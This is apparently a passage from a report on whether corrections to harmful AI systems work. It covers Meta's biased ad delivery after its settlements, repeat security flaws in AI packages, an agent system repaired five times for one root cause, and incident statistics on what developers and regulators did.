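Facebook's advertising is a clear example of harm that continued after a correction. In 2019 its owner, now called Meta, settled a case with a housing rights group and agreed to measures against discrimination. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) cites a later audit that found demographic bias in two of the company's tools for choosing an audience. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) explains that removing the options to target people by group stopped advertisers from discriminating directly, but Meta's software still decided who saw each advert. It showed job and housing adverts unevenly by race and gender even when the advertiser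 had chosen a balanced audience.

In 2023, under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta introduced a system to even out the delivery of housing adverts, and later extended it to adverts for jobs and credit. Adverts for education and insurance carry a similar risk. An inspector who checked only whether Meta had removed the targeting options would have approved a fix that left much of the harm in place.

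Tests on users can also show that a fix improved one outcome but not another. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) reports on three product teams that fixed 47 of the 83 problems they found in how well their AI products served different kinds of users. In an experiment with 69 people, those who used one team's new version understood the AI's reasoning better than those who used the original, but were no better at predicting the AI's next move.

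Security flaws are easier to track because researchers publish warnings about them. *X.js* (2026) examines packages of code that received a new warning after their developers had fixed an earlier flaw of the same type. For AI agents and tools, the typical gap between the two warnings was 11 days, compared with 2.8 years for established libraries. The new flaw was not necessarily the old one returning. The gap may be shorter because more people are searching AI packages for flaws, often with AI's help, and because a package that is only a year old cannot have a gap of 2.8 years.

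Quick repairs sometimes miss the cause. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes five successive fixes to an AI agent system for a problem that its developers could have solved by copying a single file. The developers found that the AI assistant helping to maintain the system would quickly match symptoms to plausible repairs. They now require a diagram of the causes before anyone changes the code. Incidents became less frequent in the five weeks after they adopted a new approach to maintenance, though they caution that other changes could explain the decline.

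### What this means for developers, regulators and harmed people

Xiao and colleagues' counts give some support to those who want developers to make corrections. AI companies took part in 109 of the 112 design changes and 39 of the 47 discontinuations. But they made statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in only 53. In the incidents that became public, many also acted only after outsiders had exposed the problem. Records of faults that companies fixed privately might show whether developers usually act early or often leave known faults alone until a journalist asks about them.

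Regulators investigated 220 incidents and, with other public bodies, imposed 101 of the 114 penalties. Xiao and colleagues consider regulators' cases far more likely than private lawsuits to have concrete consequences. This supports regulatory enforcement, although regulators may simply choose stronger cases. The incidents date from before the EU AI Act's duties to monitor and report took effect, so they can't be used to judge whether those duties work.

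The case for enforceable rights gets the most support, because stopping a system so rarely led to a corrected decision or a payment. But incident databases miss cases that are resolved quietly, such as when a city corrects a refusal or a shop refunds a customer. Suppose 60 of 1,000 public incidents ended in compensation, and companies privately compensated people in another 500 unrecorded incidents. The share of incidents that ended in compensation would be 37%, not 6%. If there were instead 5,000 unrecorded incidents without compensation, the share would be 1%. Operators could narrow that range by publishing how many complaints they receive, how many they uphold and what they pay.

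Records of repeat failures are also missing. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a log that could serve as a model. In it, one developer lists each failure of a system built with AI coding agents, the fix, and whether the same kind of failure happened again. The developer waits at least seven days after a fix before recording that the failure did not return. A week may be long enough for a tool in constant use, but the rent-subsidy software could pass that test in any month with four Fridays, even if its fault remained. A public log would need to state how long the operator had watched the repaired system and whether the conditions that caused the original failure had occurred since.
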